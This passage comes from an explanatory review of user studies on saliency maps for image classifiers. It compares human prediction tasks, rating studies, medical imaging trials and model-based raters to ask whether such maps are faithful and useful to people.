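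The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than the measured one. Only about two people saw each photograph with a given kind of map, so the accuracy for each photograph is a rough estimate, which weakens the measured correlation. The right answer for these photographs was also always "yes", so a person could do well by trusting the classifier and ignoring the map.

### Learning to predict the classifier

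In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict a classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from 723 of them after screening. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, one kind of map, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. Each participant completed three of these rounds.

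The new images came without maps because a map can reveal the answer, as the highlighted full stops and commas did in the film-review example.

The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had studied the images without maps, so a value above 1 means that the maps helped. The three tasks used a husky-or-wolf classifier that relied on the background, a classifier of two plant families from their leaves, and ResNet-50 on kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused:

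| Maps shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the biased husky classifier, raising average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. On leaves, the benefit was statistically significant for the two gradient methods but not for Grad-CAM. No method helped on foxes.

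Across methods and tasks, Colin and colleagues found a weak and possibly negative relationship between deletion scores and usefulness. On the first two tasks, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. With only six methods per task, this is weak evidence that better deletion scores make maps less useful, but it doesn't support the idea that they make maps more useful. One possible reason is that deletion can favour scattered maps, as it did in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Nielsen and colleagues, and people may find these harder to read than a single bright region.

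Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show where the evidence is without showing what it is. People can't tell from a bright patch on a fox's ear whether the network responds to the ear's shape, size or colour. The highlighted regions looked much alike in the two species, and across the three tasks, maps were less useful the more similar the two classes' highlighted regions were. Removing class-shared regions from a map may therefore not be enough to help people. It could narrow the map from the whole fox to the ears, but people would still have to work out which feature of the ears mattered.

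An earlier study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), had a similar result. Maps helped people notice some of the features a network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

### Three kinds of evaluation compared

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared ratings, task performance and automatic metrics. Their 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw maps from one of three methods. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three photographs from one ImageNet class, each with its map. They then estimated ResNet-50's accuracy on that class and predicted which of six other photographs it would label correctly.

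| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Energy score (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Guided Backpropagation was best on four of the seven automatic metrics, but Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than either of the other groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights, so its lead on the metrics is doubtful evidence of faithfulness as well as usefulness.

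People did slightly better with Grad-CAM than with the other two methods, but no group worked without maps, so the study can't show that any of the three helped.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people did better on classes where a method's maps had better scores. For Grad-CAM, insertion and deletion had no significant relationship with the accuracy estimates, but the energy score did. Estimates were about 1.4 points closer to the truth when the energy score was 0.1 higher. The researchers conclude that localisation may be the most useful stand-in for tests with people.

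That conclusion rests on only 12 classes, and the statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. If the network's accuracy was close to people's usual guess on the classes with high energy scores, higher scores would appear to help even if people ignored the maps. Some other relationships were also unexpected. People's estimates were better for Grad-CAM maps that changed more when the image changed slightly, although this sensitivity usually counts as a fault.

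### Decisions in medical imaging

A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that other kinds of explanation usually helped people more than saliency maps did. In one diagnostic study it covers, maps alone didn't raise accuracy, but maps shown with the AI's predictions and scores did. The predictions and scores might have produced that gain without the maps.

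*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* that raises the same problem. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each checked 50 head scans for bleeding. They worked without AI, with AI predictions alone, or with predictions and markings on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

When the AI was right and marked the scan, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI. For a clinician who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, that would rise to about 81%. But this comparison includes the benefit of receiving a correct prediction, so it doesn't show what the markings added. Yesil's only direct comparison of predictions with and without markings is a rating, in which clinicians found the marked version more useful. The markings also may not have come from a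 CAM.

### A change to the maps that helped

*Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) includes user studies that compare different maps for the same images. The paper considers cameras that blur photographs to protect privacy. Blur can make a Grad-CAM map highlight the wrong part of an image. In one blurred photograph of a man with a fish, the map for "fish" highlighted the man.

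Researchers trained a new network to predict the right label for a blurred photograph and to produce a Grad-CAM map like the one an ordinary network gives for the clear version. In the main test, 155 people saw clear, weakly blurred and strongly blurred photographs, each with a label and a map, and divided 100% among ten possible labels.

When photographs were weakly blurred, people chose the wrong label 18.2% of the time with the ordinary network's maps and 9.5% of the time with the new maps. Their confidence in the right label rose from 75.4% to 82.8%. On clear photographs, people chose the right label about 99% of the time with either set of maps. On strongly blurred photographs, they chose it about 80% of the time, and the new maps made no difference.

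Participants nevertheless preferred the new maps under strong blur, rating their helpfulness at 0.60 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.49 for the ordinary maps. Ratings alone would have suggested a benefit that didn't appear in participants' answers.

The improvement under weak blur is good evidence that a better-placed map can help people identify an object. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, which Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim define as similarity to the map for the clear photograph. They acknowledge that the ordinary maps, although misplaced, reflect how the ordinary network reached its output. The new maps explain a different network and may be faithful to it, but the study didn't test this by removing the highlighted pixels. The researchers also warn that someone could use the same kind of training to make an unfair model look fair.

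### Replacing the raters with a model

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers train or prompt a model to predict what people would say. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected ratings from 24 people for 20 explanation methods, including several CAMs, and trained a model called PASTA-score to predict them. For the first question, raters judged whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class, which is close to the definition of plausibility.

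When Kazmierczak and colleagues chose maps by PASTA-score alone, the maps began to highlight regions with no apparent basis and to omit others. The score also favoured large heatmaps, so, like Average Drop, it can reward a method for highlighting more of the image. The researchers warn that optimising this score alone ignores the model's true behaviour.

They also report that choosing the method with the best PASTA-score for each image did not reduce faithfulness. The average correlation on their faithfulness test was 0.063 for the chosen maps and 0.058 across all methods. Both values are close to zero, so faithfulness was low to begin with.

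*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, transparency and faithfulness. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with those of 48 people. The explanations were for predictions from tables of data, such as whether a telephone customer would leave, so the result doesn't show how well the model would judge heatmaps.

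The correlation also comes from only 32 pairs of averages, one for each of eight qualities in four written explanations. It could be high simply because people and the language model both rated some qualities higher than others. If both gave every explanation about 6 for clarity and 3 for transparency, the correlation would be strong even if they disagreed about which explanation was clearest. Calculated separately for each quality, the correlation ranged from −0.89 to 1.00, but each of these figures is based on only four explanations.

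High agreement wouldn't show that the ratings measure faithfulness either. For one question, participants and GPT-5.4 rate how closely the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, but neither can see that reasoning from the explanation. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's ratings on this question with the results of a test much like deletion, which removes the most important features first, and found a correlation of −0.127. The ratings correlated much more strongly, at up to 0.749, with whether an explanation stayed the same after small changes to the input.

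The prompt also named the explanation method, so the method's reputation may have influenced GPT-5.4's answers. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend their system for screening large numbers of explanations but say it doesn't replace studies with people.

### When a false map helps

Better task performance doesn't prove that a map is faithful either. In the X-ray example, the false map of the tumour could help a doctor more than the faithful map of the printed cross.

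A map can also help just by making people more willing to accept the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, and people reject a quarter of its correct labels and three quarters of its wrong ones. They judge 75% of the labels correctly. A meaningless but convincing map that made them accept every label would raise this to 80%. The same map would do harm where the classifier is usually wrong. On the dog photographs that Nguyen and colleagues had altered to fool the network, explanations tended to make people accept its mistakes.

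A false map can get high ratings from people even more easily, because it only has to look plausible. Zhang, Li and colleagues still consider human evaluation useful for finding faults in a model.

The prediction task of Colin and colleagues protects better against false maps, because it scores people's predictions against the network's actual output. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, people shown a false map that highlights the dog's face will learn the wrong rule and wrongly predict its output when a husky stands on grass. A map that helps people predict such cases probably contains some accurate information about the network.

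A map that fails the prediction task may still be faithful. On the fox photographs, the maps could have been wrong, or they could have highlighted the right regions without showing people what mattered there. Removing the highlighted pixels, or testing the method on a network whose evidence is known, can help distinguish these two possibilities, but neither measures whether a person would learn anything from the map.
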